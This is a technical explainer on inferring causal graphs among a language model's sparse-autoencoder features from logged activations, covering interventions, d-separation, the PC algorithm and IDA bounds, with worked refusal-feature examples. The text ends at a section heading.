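# Inferring causal structure among a language model's internal features from observed activations

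## Features, interventions and causal graphs

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone with the model's weights can read every intermediate number. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's behaviour from these numbers. Some break the numbers down into thousands of *features*, each of which tends to respond to something a person can name (a city, a legal term, a request for something dangerous), and then ask which features cause the model's behaviour. They usually answer by experiment, changing a feature while the model runs and watching the output. The alternative is to record the features over a large body of ordinary text, without changing them, and infer what causes could have produced the statistical patterns in the record. Epidemiologists and economists have long reasoned this way because they often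 cannot run the experiment. It is much less settled whether this works for language models, where the experiment is usually possible.

### Activations and features

Current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes along the way, in the residual stream or inside a layer.

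Single activations make poor units of explanation, since one number often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to re-express an activation vector in better units. Its encoder maps the vector h to a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, the result is

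h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + ε

Each dⱼ is a fixed unit vector, and zⱼ is the amount of that direction present at this token. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalizes both the size of ε and the total size of the z's, and the second penalty pushes most of the z's to zero. A feature is one coordinate zⱼ together with its direction dⱼ, and it "fires" on a token when zⱼ is above zero.

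Marks and colleagues worked on Pythia-70M, a very small model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They gave each SAE 64 features for every number in the vector, so 32,768 features, and trained one SAE for each of three sites per layer. That comes to about 590,000 features. The error terms still held between 1 and 15% of the variance. The units did prove useful: on choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, where about 1,500 individual neurons explained half. (The comparison flatters the features somewhat, as some of those nodes were error terms, each of them a whole vector.)

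The features describe the model but are not part of it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) emphasizes that later layers take h as input, never z. To set a feature to a chosen value, a researcher has to edit h, and running the edited vector through the encoder again may not return that value.

### Changing a feature

*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution. In zero-ablation, the researcher subtracts zⱼdⱼ from h wherever the feature fires, then continues the forward pass. Mean-ablation sets the feature to its average value instead of zero. Methods also differ in whether they keep the error term ε. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) keeps it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) zeroes the chosen features in z, decodes, and replaces h with the reconstruction, which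 also removes ε.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, so h becomes h + αd. The researcher picks α, often by raising it until the behaviour changes.

*Activation patching* copies a value from one run of the model into another. Marks and colleagues use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" as an example. The researcher runs the second prompt and stores one activation, then runs the first prompt with that activation replaced by the stored value. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the activation carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. The change in the output is the activation's *indirect effect*.

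In each case the researcher overrides something that the model would otherwise have computed, and that is what makes it an intervention.

### Observing and intervening

Let X be a feature and Y an output, such as whether the model refuses a request. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among texts where X happened to take the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x regardless of the text. Questions about what drives behaviour concern this second probability, but logged activations directly give only the first.

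Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a representation may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both. In an invented example, an early layer detects harmful requests. This detection causes refusal and separately makes a later feature X fire, but nothing downstream uses X. One prompt in five is harmful. X fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of the others. The model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of the others, whether or not X fires. It therefore refuses 67% of the prompts on which X fires and 7% of those on which it does not. These rates make X look like an excellent refusal feature, but switching it on for every prompt or ablating it leaves the overall refusal rate at 23%.

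Joad and colleagues looked for refusal features by comparing how often each feature fires on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide perfectly in those two groups, so a feature that only responds to harm can score as well as one that causes refusal. They then steered with the average direction of the ten best features, and refusals rose, which is evidence about the features' combined effect but doesn't establish the effect of any individual feature. Guo and colleagues summarize the general practice as "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." In an example they chose after the fact, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and an observational score ranks the features by importance. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature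 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Causal graphs

Getting from the first kind of probability to the second takes a model of what causes what. A *structural causal model* writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out. With T for the early detection of harm, the refusal example becomes

T = f₁(u₁), X = f₂(T, u₂), Y = f₃(T, u₃)

An intervention do(X = 1) replaces the second equation with X = 1 and leaves the equations for T and Y unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call the claim that the other equations stay unchanged the autonomy assumption. It fails in some systems, where forcing one variable to take a value changes how the others work.

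A *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) shows the same information without the functions. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows returns to its start. Here the arrows are T → X and T → Y, so T is a *parent* of X and Y. If following the arrows forward from one variable leads to another, the first is an *ancestor* of the second, and the second is a *descendant* of the first. By convention, every variable is also its own ancestor and descendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) suggests picturing an intervention on a variable as breaking the arrows that point into it.

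*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a neural network's computation as a causal graph in which every component is a step between input and output. Researchers can recover this graph without statistics, but it is far too large to explain anything. They want a much smaller graph, over features and behaviour, that still predicts the effects of interventions.

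A graph also has consequences for observed data, and the rule for reading them off is *d-separation*. It asks whether holding some set of variables fixed blocks each path between X and Y, where a path may run along arrows in either direction. Every path consists of three patterns:

- Chain, X → M → Y: X acts on Y through M, and holding M fixed blocks the path.
- Fork, X ← M → Y: M causes both, and holding M fixed blocks the path.
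- Collider, X → M ← Y: both cause M; the path starts out blocked, and holding M or a descendant of M fixed opens it.

The chosen set d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. People tend to make mistakes with colliders. Suppose a dangerous topic and a missing attachment can each trigger a refusal, and the two are unrelated in the text as a whole. Among refused prompts, the absence of one makes the other more likely. Anyone who collects activations only from refusals is therefore holding a collider (refusal) fixed, perhaps without noticing.

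Three assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the first, the *Markov condition*, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Therefore, if a set of variables d-separates X from Y in the graph, X and Y are independent in the data given that set. In the refusal example, T d-separates the other two variables, so among harmful prompts alone, whether X fires is independent of whether the model refuses.

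*Faithfulness* is the converse condition, that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails if, for example, X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through M, because X and Y then look unrelated even though X affects Y along both paths. In linear models, such exact cancellations have probability zero if one draws the coefficients at random from a continuous distribution. But Wang and colleagues note that near-cancellations can take up a substantial part of the space of possible models, and in a finite sample a near-cancellation can look just like an exact one.

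*Causal sufficiency* requires the recorded variables to include every common cause of any two of them. If T isn't recorded in the example, X and Y are still correlated but no other recorded variable explains the correlation, so a method that assumes sufficiency will connect them directly. SAE data is prone to omitting common causes, if only because researchers who record z usually leave out ε.

When T is in the record and the graph is right, the logged data alone are enough:

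P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₜ P(Y | X = x, T = t) P(T = t)

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side of the formula gives a refusal probability of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23, whether X is on or off. The formula therefore removes the 60-point gap without any intervention on the model. Using it requires data with X on and with X off for both harmful and harmless prompts. It also requires the causal graph, which nobody knows in advance for features.

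### Reasons to infer causes from observation

The most obvious reason to infer causal structure from observed activations is to save compute. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to the Qwen3 models, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because ablating one feature and running the rest of the model shows its effect on every later feature at once. Measuring overall effects therefore takes one ablation per feature and prompt. The number of pairs matters more when testing whether one feature acts on another directly or through a third, because the intermediate features must then be held fixed as well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the compute argument to support its method, CircuitLasso, and reports circuits about as accurate as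 those from the best intervention-based methods at a fraction of the compute.

A second motive is that interventions can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B strongly along the direction of a feature that activates on names unfamiliar to the model, which raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range, only at the name, changed that rate by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Setting it there to the level that steering reaches, beyond any value they had recorded, changed the rate by 12 points. Most of what steering seemed to show about this feature therefore came from values that ordinary text does not produce.

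Patching can also produce states outside the natural range, even when each copied value is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre. They found such shifts with several common methods. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and may do so while still producing the behaviour the researcher expected.

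*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. This does not by itself show that steering is harmful, because prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so even a tiny, harmless edit will almost surely miss every natural state. The important questions are how far an edit moves an activation from natural states and whether later layers respond to the difference. Che and Li's measurements are better evidence on these questions than the theorem is.

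Recorded activations avoid the problem entirely, since they all come from states the model did visit. A careful intervention can nearly avoid it too. Che and Li's remedy for excessive steering was to intervene at natural values. They showed that this can work by setting a refusal direction to its average level on refused prompts, which raised refusals by 29 points. Their results are a much stronger argument against careless steering than for giving up experiments.

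Sometimes only recorded activations are available. An outside auditor might receive logs without the weights, or a developer might have retired the model that produced them. It is hard to say how often this happens. Usually, anyone who can record activations can also intervene, because software that reads a vector from a running model can nearly always write one back. The same access gives gradients, which can approximate many interventions with little compute. Marks and colleagues, for example, use two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each feature. Observational inference should therefore be compared with this approximation rather than with ablating every feature in turn, which is much slower. An observational method has to use even less compute, be more accurate, or find something about how features depend on one another in ordinary text that the approximation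 misses.

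## From independence tests to an equivalence class: the PC algorithm

Adjusting for a common cause requires a causal graph, and for features the graph must be inferred from the data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Its input is a table with one row per token and one column per variable. PC tests which pairs of variables are independent given others, then uses the results to build a single graph that represents every DAG consistent with them. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency.

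Four invented variables are enough to show the whole procedure. Let A be a feature for chemical names, B a feature for dangerous requests, C a feature for a refusal rule in the prompt, and Y a score for how strongly the model refuses. Suppose that

B = 0.8A + noise

Y = 0.5B + 0.5C + noise

A, C and the two noise terms are Gaussian and independent of one another, and the noise has whatever variance brings B and Y to a variance of 1 (0.36 for B and 0.5 for Y). Then A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and Y of 0.5, C and Y of 0.5, and A and Y of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. C has zero correlation with both A and B. PC receives the data but not the equations. (Real SAE features are far from Gaussian, which calls for other tests than the one below.)

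### Which graphs the data can tell apart

Independence tests cannot always single out one DAG, even with unlimited data. For example, the chain A → B → Y, the reversed chain A ← B ← Y and the fork A ← B → Y all imply that A and Y are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. The first chain factors the joint distribution as P(a)P(b | a)P(y | b), and the fork factors it as P(b)P(a | b)P(y | b). These products are equal because P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b), so every distribution that fits one graph fits the other. Tests can distinguish the collider A → B ← Y from these graphs because it makes A and Y marginally independent but dependent given B.

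A *v-structure* is a collider X → M ← Y with no arrow between X and Y. Verma and Pearl proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990) that two DAGs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. (*Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits Frydenberg with the result as well.) DAGs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and a Markov equivalence class is the set of all DAGs equivalent to a given one.

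One half of the proof also explains why PC works. If an arrow joins two variables, no conditioning set can block it, so the variables remain dependent. If no arrow joins them, their combined parents d-separate them. Two variables are therefore adjacent exactly when no set separates them, so equivalent graphs have the same skeleton.

Let X and Y both be adjacent to M but not to each other. If M is a collider between them, holding M fixed opens the path through M, so no set that separates X from Y contains M. If M is not a collider, only holding M fixed blocks that path, so every separating set contains M. The independences alone therefore also determine whether M is a collider. This argument works only if some set separates X from Y. No set does when X and Y are adjacent, which is why the theorem leaves out colliders whose parents are adjacent.

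Verma and Pearl proved the other half by induction, showing that when two graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures, every open path in one has a corresponding open path in the other.

### Removing edges

PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes the edge wherever it finds a separating set. The obvious way to look for one is to try every subset of the other variables, but with 30 variables that already means 268 million subsets per pair. Maathuis and Nandy (2015), in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, explain the shortcut. If any set separates two variables, then the parents of one of them do. Nobody knows the parents yet, but they are all neighbours in the true graph, and as long as the tests make no mistakes PC never removes a true edge. It is therefore enough to try subsets of each variable's current neighbours, smallest first:

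1. Test every pair without conditioning on anything, and remove the edge if the two are independent.
2. Test every pair that still has an edge given each single current neighbour of either variable.
3. Repeat with conditioning sets of two neighbours, then three, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a set.

Whenever PC removes an edge, it stores the separating set it found, because the next stage needs it.

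For Gaussian variables, X and Y are independent given a set S exactly when their *partial correlation* given S is zero. This is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each variable its best linear prediction from S. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, compute it one conditioning variable at a time. Let h be any member of S, and let R be S without h. Then

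ρ(X,Y | S) = [ρ(X,Y | R) − ρ(X,h | R) ρ(Y,h | R)] / √[(1 − ρ(X,h | R)²)(1 − ρ(Y,h | R)²)]

With one conditioning variable, R is empty and the right-hand side contains only ordinary correlations. For A and Y given B, it gives

(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.25)] = 0

The full run on the example, taking the variables in alphabetical order with Y last, has eleven distinct tests:

| Pair | Given | Correlation | Edge |
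|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | nothing | 0.80 | keep |
| A, C | nothing | 0 | remove |
| A, Y | nothing | 0.40 | keep |
| B, C | nothing | 0 | remove |
| B, Y | nothing | 0.50 | keep |
| C, Y | nothing | 0.50 | keep |
| A, B | Y | 0.76 | keep |
| A, Y | B | 0 | remove |
| B, Y | A | 0.33 | keep |
| B, Y | C | 0.58 | keep |
| C, Y | B | 0.58 | keep |

PC stops here because a test with two conditioning variables would need a variable with three neighbours, and no variable now has more than two. The skeleton is A – B – Y – C. The correlation of 0.4 between chemical names and refusal runs entirely through B.

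### Orienting edges

PC next checks every *unshielded triple* X – M – Y, where X and Y have no edge between them. If M is not in the separating set that PC stored for X and Y, M is a collider and PC orients the triple as X → M ← Y. The example has two such triples. In A – B – Y, the separating set for A and Y was {B}, so B is not a collider. In B – Y – C, the separating set for B and C was empty, so PC orients the triple as B → Y ← C.

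The numbers bear this out. The partial correlation of B and C given Y is

(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.25)] = −0.33

Holding the refusal score fixed makes its two causes dependent, as with any collider. PC relies on the stored separating set and never tests for this dependence. The recovery procedure in Verma and Pearl's paper does test for it, by retesting each non-adjacent pair with the common neighbour added to the conditioning set.

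The v-structures usually leave some edges undirected. Three rules orient more of them, here in the wording of Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, slightly adapted:

- R1: if X → M – Z, and X and Z are not adjacent, orient M → Z. The other direction would make M a collider, and PC would have found that v-structure already.
- R2: if X → M → Z and X – Z, orient X → Z. The other direction would close a cycle.
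- R3: if X – K → Z, X – L → Z and X – Z, and K and L are not adjacent, orient X → Z. The other direction would force either a cycle or a new v-structure.

Meek (2013, originally published in 1995) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* that repeating these rules until none applies orients every edge whose direction all members of the class share, and no others. The resulting graph is the CPDAG. A fourth rule is needed only when the researcher adds knowledge from outside the data, such as which of two features comes first in the network.

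None of the rules applies to the example, because no arrow points into A or B. The CPDAG is therefore

A – B → Y ← C

and the class has two members, A → B → Y ← C and A ← B → Y ← C. PC has established from observation alone that B and C are causes of refusal, provided its assumptions hold. It cannot establish whether the model uses chemical names to recognize dangerous requests or the other way round. That matters a good deal to anyone thinking of ablating A, which changes refusals under the first graph and has no effect on them under the second.

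How many edges PC can orient depends heavily on details elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the refusal rule also made the danger feature respond more strongly, which adds C → B. A and C are still independent, so PC finds the v-structure A → B ← C. R1 then orients B → Y and R2 orients C → Y, so every edge has a direction. If the added arrow is B → C instead, the graph has no v-structures, so all four edges stay undirected and the class has eight members.

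### How large a class can be

Each connected group of undirected edges in a CPDAG can be oriented independently of the others, so the number of DAGs in the equivalence class is the product of the number of orientations each group allows. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2022) gives a small example in which one group allows three orientations and another two, for six DAGs in total. It also presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for counting the DAGs in a class.

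For a single group of p nodes, the class is smallest when the edges form a tree and largest when all the nodes are adjacent to one another. A tree gives p members, because any node can be the root and every edge must then point away from it. Otherwise, some node would have two incoming arrows, creating a new v-structure. If all the nodes are adjacent, there are no unshielded triples, so every ordering of the nodes gives a different valid DAG and the class has p! members, or 3,628,800 for ten nodes.

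The typical size of an equivalence class depends on which graphs are counted. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted all classes on up to ten nodes and found that single-member classes are the most common. They found about 0.267 classes per DAG, or fewer than four DAGs per class on average. The average is small because most possible graphs are dense, with about half of all possible edges, and dense graphs have many v-structures. He, Jia and Yu (2015), in *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found that the classes of sparse graphs grow roughly exponentially with the number of nodes. A class on 50 nodes with 250 edges can have more than 10²⁴ members. PC is practical only for sparse graphs, so these large classes are the relevant ones.

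A huge equivalence class can still be informative about a particular feature. If twenty separate pairs of features are each joined by an undirected edge, the class contains 2²⁰ DAGs, about a million, but each of those features has only two possible sets of parents.

### Testing with a finite sample

Real data give an estimate r of each partial correlation, which is almost never exactly zero. Kalisch and Bühlmann use Fisher's z-transform to decide whether r is close enough:

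z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For n independent observations and a conditioning set of |S| variables, z is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − |S| − 3). PC keeps the edge if

√(n − |S| − 3) · |z| > Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α is the significance level. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 2.58. For 1,000 tokens and one conditioning variable, the edge survives if |r| exceeds about 0.08.

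PC removes an edge when a test fails to reject independence at significance level α, so it treats a failure to detect dependence as independence. Small samples and small values of α therefore give sparser graphs. PC also runs so many tests that α is a poor guide to the error rate of the whole graph, and Maathuis and Nandy recommend treating α as a tuning parameter.

One wrong test result can cause further errors in the graph. With only 50 tokens from the four-variable example, the true correlation of 0.4 between A and Y gives a test statistic of about 2.9 on average, and in more than a third of samples the statistic falls below the cutoff of 2.58. When that happens, PC removes the edge A – Y in the first round and stores an empty separating set. If the other edges are correct, PC then draws A → B ← Y because B is not in that set, which makes refusal a cause of the danger feature. The other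 triple still gives B → Y ← C, so the two v-structures give the edge between B and Y opposite directions. Colombo and Maathuis report that the standard software of the time let the later v-structure overwrite the earlier one. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008), the paper that introduced IDA, also warns of such conflicts. It adds that PC can return a graph that represents no equivalence class, because every way of directing its edges creates a cycle or a new v-structure.

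PC's output can also depend on the order of the columns. Suppose PC wrongly removes the edge between X₃ and X₄. If X₂ and X₄ are independent only given X₁ and X₃ together, PC may never run the test that separates them, because X₃ is no longer a neighbour of X₄. If it had tested X₂ and X₄ first, it would have correctly removed the edge between them. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC with 25 random column orderings on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples. Each run produced about 5,000 edges. Roughly 1,500 edges appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared in at most half of them.

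Their remedy, *PC-stable*, fixes each variable's list of neighbours at the start of a round and updates it only when the round ends. Removing an edge then doesn't affect the other tests in that round, so the skeleton no longer depends on the order. The tests within a round can also run in parallel, which is an advantage at the scale of an SAE. The arrowheads may still depend on the order, so Colombo and Maathuis offer further variants. One checks all the separating sets it can find for an unshielded triple and decides by majority.

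Researchers studying a language model can record millions of tokens instead of 63, so chance errors of this kind should be far less common. But PC-stable does not correct the errors that come from using a test unsuited to the data, and neither does recording more tokens.

### When PC finds the right class

Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that PC finds the correct skeleton with probability approaching 1 as n grows, even when there are many more variables than observations. Besides independent observations, the proof requires four things:

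- The data are Gaussian, and the distribution is faithful to the DAG.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The graph is sparse: no variable has more than O(n^(1−b)) neighbours, for some b between 0 and 1 (b = 1 is allowed).
- Every partial correlation that is not zero has an absolute value of at least cₙ, where cₙ may shrink with n but no faster than n^(−d), for some d between 0 and b/2. All partial correlations also stay below some fixed limit under 1.

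The probability of an error then falls as exp(−Cn^(1−2d)) for some constant C. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) states that under such conditions PC is consistent for the whole CPDAG, including the arrowheads.

The second condition is easy to meet, because a researcher can record more tokens than there are features. The fourth is demanding because it excludes near-cancellations as well as exact ones, with a margin that depends on the sample size. Its upper limit also excludes pairs of features that are almost copies of each other, and a large dictionary may well contain some. The Gaussian condition fails for features that are zero on most tokens.

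The proof also needs a particular significance level, αₙ = 2(1 − Φ(√n cₙ/2)). With this level in the Fisher test, PC keeps an edge when |z| is larger than about cₙ/2, half the size of the weakest nonzero partial correlation. This sets a threshold for the strength of the dependence, whereas a fixed α of 0.01 sets one for the strength of the evidence. Because cₙ is not known in advance, the user has to decide how weak a dependence to ignore.

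PC performs less well on small samples. In simulations with ten variables and 50 observations, Kalisch and Bühlmann found that PC recovered 57% of the true edges, and that 91% of the edges it reported were real. A rival method, which searches for the equivalence class with the best score, recovered 85% of the true edges, but only 71% of the edges it reported were real. PC's main error in this setting is missing true edges, which is a reason for caution when interpreting an absent edge between two features.

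### The number of tests for 16,384 features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features each for the tiny Pythia-70M. An SAE half that size, with 16,384 features, has about 134 million pairs of features. Testing each pair once without conditioning takes little compute because it only requires the correlation matrix. If no edges drop out, testing each pair given every other single feature takes about 2.2 trillion tests, or 37 minutes at a billion tests per second. At the same rate, conditioning on two features takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ tests, or 208 days, and conditioning on three takes around 3,000 years. These figures are for partial correlations, which take only a few arithmetic operations each. Tests suited to non-Gaussian data can be much slower.

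PC avoids most of this work only if the early rounds remove most edges. If every feature has 100 neighbours left after the first round, the second takes at most about 160 million tests. But with α = 0.01, even if all the features were independent, each would keep about 1% of its edges by chance, or 164 neighbours. Recording more text lets the test detect weaker correlations, so it removes fewer edges. With a million tokens, it detects any correlation above about 0.0026, and probably few pairs of features in ordinary text are less related than that. So the first round needs a cut-off on the size of the correlation, as in the consistency proof, and this cut-off largely determines how dense the resulting graph is.

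Better algorithms can reduce the number of tests, but there is a limit. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) note that the number of tests PC needs can grow exponentially with the largest number of neighbours. In their own algorithm the exponent depends instead on s, the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected edges in the CPDAG, and s is often much smaller. They also proved that any method based on independence tests needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests to be sure of the equivalence class. That is about a billion tests when s is 30 and about 10¹⁵ when s is 50.

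Most of the computation comes from not knowing the causal order of the variables. Franquesa Monés and colleagues point out that, given an order in which causes always precede their effects, one test per pair would be enough, conditioning on every other variable that comes before the later one in the pair. The whole SAE would then need 134 million tests, though many would condition on thousands of variables. A transformer's layers provide part of such an order, but features from the same layer have no order among themselves.

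In practice, a researcher has to reduce the problem before running PC. Maathuis and Nandy describe the algorithm as feasible for sparse graphs with thousands of variables, and a single layer with 16,384 features is already near that limit. One option is to keep only a few hundred features that seem relevant to the behaviour. Another is to learn the graph only around a chosen variable, such as the refusal score. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Yu, Li and Liu, 2016) surveys several algorithms that look for the chosen variable's direct causes and effects and ignore the rest of the graph.

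Screening out edges is much safer than screening out variables. If two features are independent, PC would have removed the edge between them anyway. But leaving out a feature may remove a common cause of two others, and then causal sufficiency fails. Suppose that B → A is the true direction in the example, so that chemical names have no effect on refusal, and that the researcher drops B before running PC. PC then keeps the edge between A and Y, and since A and C are still independent, it returns A → Y ← C. This graph falsely implies that the chemical-names feature directly causes refusal, whereas with B in the data, PC correctly left open whether A affects Y.

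## From an equivalence class to bounds on effects: IDA

In the refusal example, PC left two possible graphs, one in which the chemical-names feature A causes the danger feature B and one in which B causes A. The two graphs imply different effects of ablating A on refusal, Y. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann introduced IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent") in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*. IDA computes the effect of A on Y for every DAG in the equivalence class and reports all the results. The true effect is among them if the class contains the true graph.

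### Adjusting for the parents

The *total effect* of X on Y is the change in the expected value of Y when an intervention raises X by one unit. In a linear model with a known graph, multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y and adding the products gives the total effect. In A → B → Y ← C, the only directed path from A to Y goes through B, so the total effect of A on Y is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

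IDA uses a shortcut that needs only the parents of X:

- If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero, because the graph has no cycles.
- Otherwise, regress Y on X and the parents of X. The coefficient of X is the total effect.

This works because, with the parents of X held fixed, every path between X and Y that doesn't carry an effect of X is blocked. If such a path starts with an arrow into X, it passes through a parent of X, and holding that parent fixed blocks it. If it starts with an arrow out of X, it must contain a collider that descends from X. The collider blocks the path, and holding the parents of X fixed can't unblock it because none of them descends from X. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) shows that in linear models the shortcut is correct for any noise distribution, since the regression coefficient and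 the total effect both depend only on covariances.

Applied to both graphs, it gives:

| Feature | Effect if A → B | Effect if A ← B | Smallest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (no parents) | 0 (parent B) | 0 |
| B | 0.5 (parent A) | 0.5 (no parents) | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 (no parents) | 0.5 (no parents) | 0.5 |

IDA keeps the possible effects of each feature as a *multiset*, a set that also records repeats, so B has {0.5, 0.5} and A has {0.4, 0}. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. For B, this bound equals the true effect, even though we don't know whether A causes B or B causes A. For A, the bound is zero, although its effect in the equations that generated the data is 0.4. The largest value is more useful for A because it shows that A's effect is at most 0.4.

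An ordinary regression of Y on all the features at once does not generally estimate their total effects. It gives A a coefficient of zero because it holds B fixed, and A affects Y only through B. The original paper has a more extreme example, in which X₂ drives both X₁ and X₃ with coefficient 0.8, and each of those drives Y with coefficient 1. The regression coefficients of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 0 and 1, but their total effects are 1, 1.6 and 1, so X₂ looks irrelevant in the regression even though it has the largest total effect.

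### Listing parent sets instead of graphs

Going through every DAG in the class soon becomes impossible. In the original timings, this basic version of IDA took 17.6 seconds on average with nine covariates, and with 14 at least one run in ten was unfinished after 48 hours. But the regressions depend on the graph only through the parents of X, so IDA's local version lists possible parent sets instead:

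1. Take the parents that the CPDAG already gives X, and the neighbours that an undirected edge joins to X.
2. For each subset S of those neighbours, make the members of S parents of X and the other neighbours children.
3. Discard S if this creates a new v-structure at X, which happens when two members of S are not adjacent.
4. Otherwise, regress Y on X, its existing parents and S, and record the coefficient of X (or zero if Y is among the parents).

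Step 3 checks only the immediate surroundings of X, but Maathuis and her colleagues proved that every parent set it accepts occurs in some DAG in the class. The undirected edges of a CPDAG form separate groups in which every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two non-consecutive nodes. Unless all the nodes of such a group are adjacent to one another, it contains two non-adjacent nodes, each with neighbours that are all adjacent to one another. X and the members of S are all adjacent to one another, so at least one of those two nodes lies outside them. We point all of that node's undirected edges towards it, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining nodes. No step creates a v-structure, because the node's new parents are adjacent, or a cycle, because none of these edges leaves the node. Once all the remaining nodes are adjacent to one another, we can direct their edges according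 to any order, so we put S first, then X, then the rest. The result is a DAG in the class in which X has exactly the chosen parents.

The local version therefore finds the same distinct values as the basic one. It took 2.8 seconds with 99 covariates. In a group of ten features that are all adjacent to one another, each feature has only 2⁹ = 512 possible parent sets, although the group has millions of orderings. The number of parent sets doubles with each feature added to the group, so a large cluster of near-synonyms would make the local version impractical too.

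The local version doesn't report how many graphs give each value. In an example from Maathuis and Nandy, the effect is 1 in six graphs and −1 in a seventh, and the local version reports {1, −1}. The missing counts matter only to someone willing to treat all the graphs as equally likely.

The local version is also less sensitive to mistakes elsewhere in the graph, because it needs only the neighbourhood of X to be right. A variant of IDA first checks whether the CPDAG allows any directed path from X to Y, and reports an effect of exactly zero if it doesn't. This improves the results when the graph is accurate, but one reversed arrow far from X can make the variant report zero for a real effect.

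### Assumptions and consistency

Like PC, IDA assumes that the data are Gaussian, that the distribution is Markov and faithful to the true DAG, and that no common causes are unmeasured. The original paper also assumes that the covariates have equal variance, but only to make their effects comparable.

The consistency theorem requires the conditions under which PC finds the right class, plus a lower bound on a ratio of variances. For every X and every set S of its neighbours, the variance of X that S leaves unexplained, divided by the variance of Y that X and S together leave unexplained, must stay above some fixed positive number. Otherwise the regressions are too unstable, which can happen when one feature nearly duplicates another. Under these conditions, the estimated multisets and their minimums and maximums converge to the true ones for all covariates at once, even if there are many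 more covariates than observations.

The first application used 71 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the activity of 4,088 genes as covariates and vitamin B₂ production as the outcome. With α = 0.01, 77.5% of the genes had a single possible effect and none had more than five. But a small multiset is weak evidence that the graph is correct, because false edges can orient their neighbours just as true ones do. With α = 0.5, where a test has an even chance of keeping an edge between two independent variables, the share of genes with a single possible effect rises to 98%.

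### Several interventions at once

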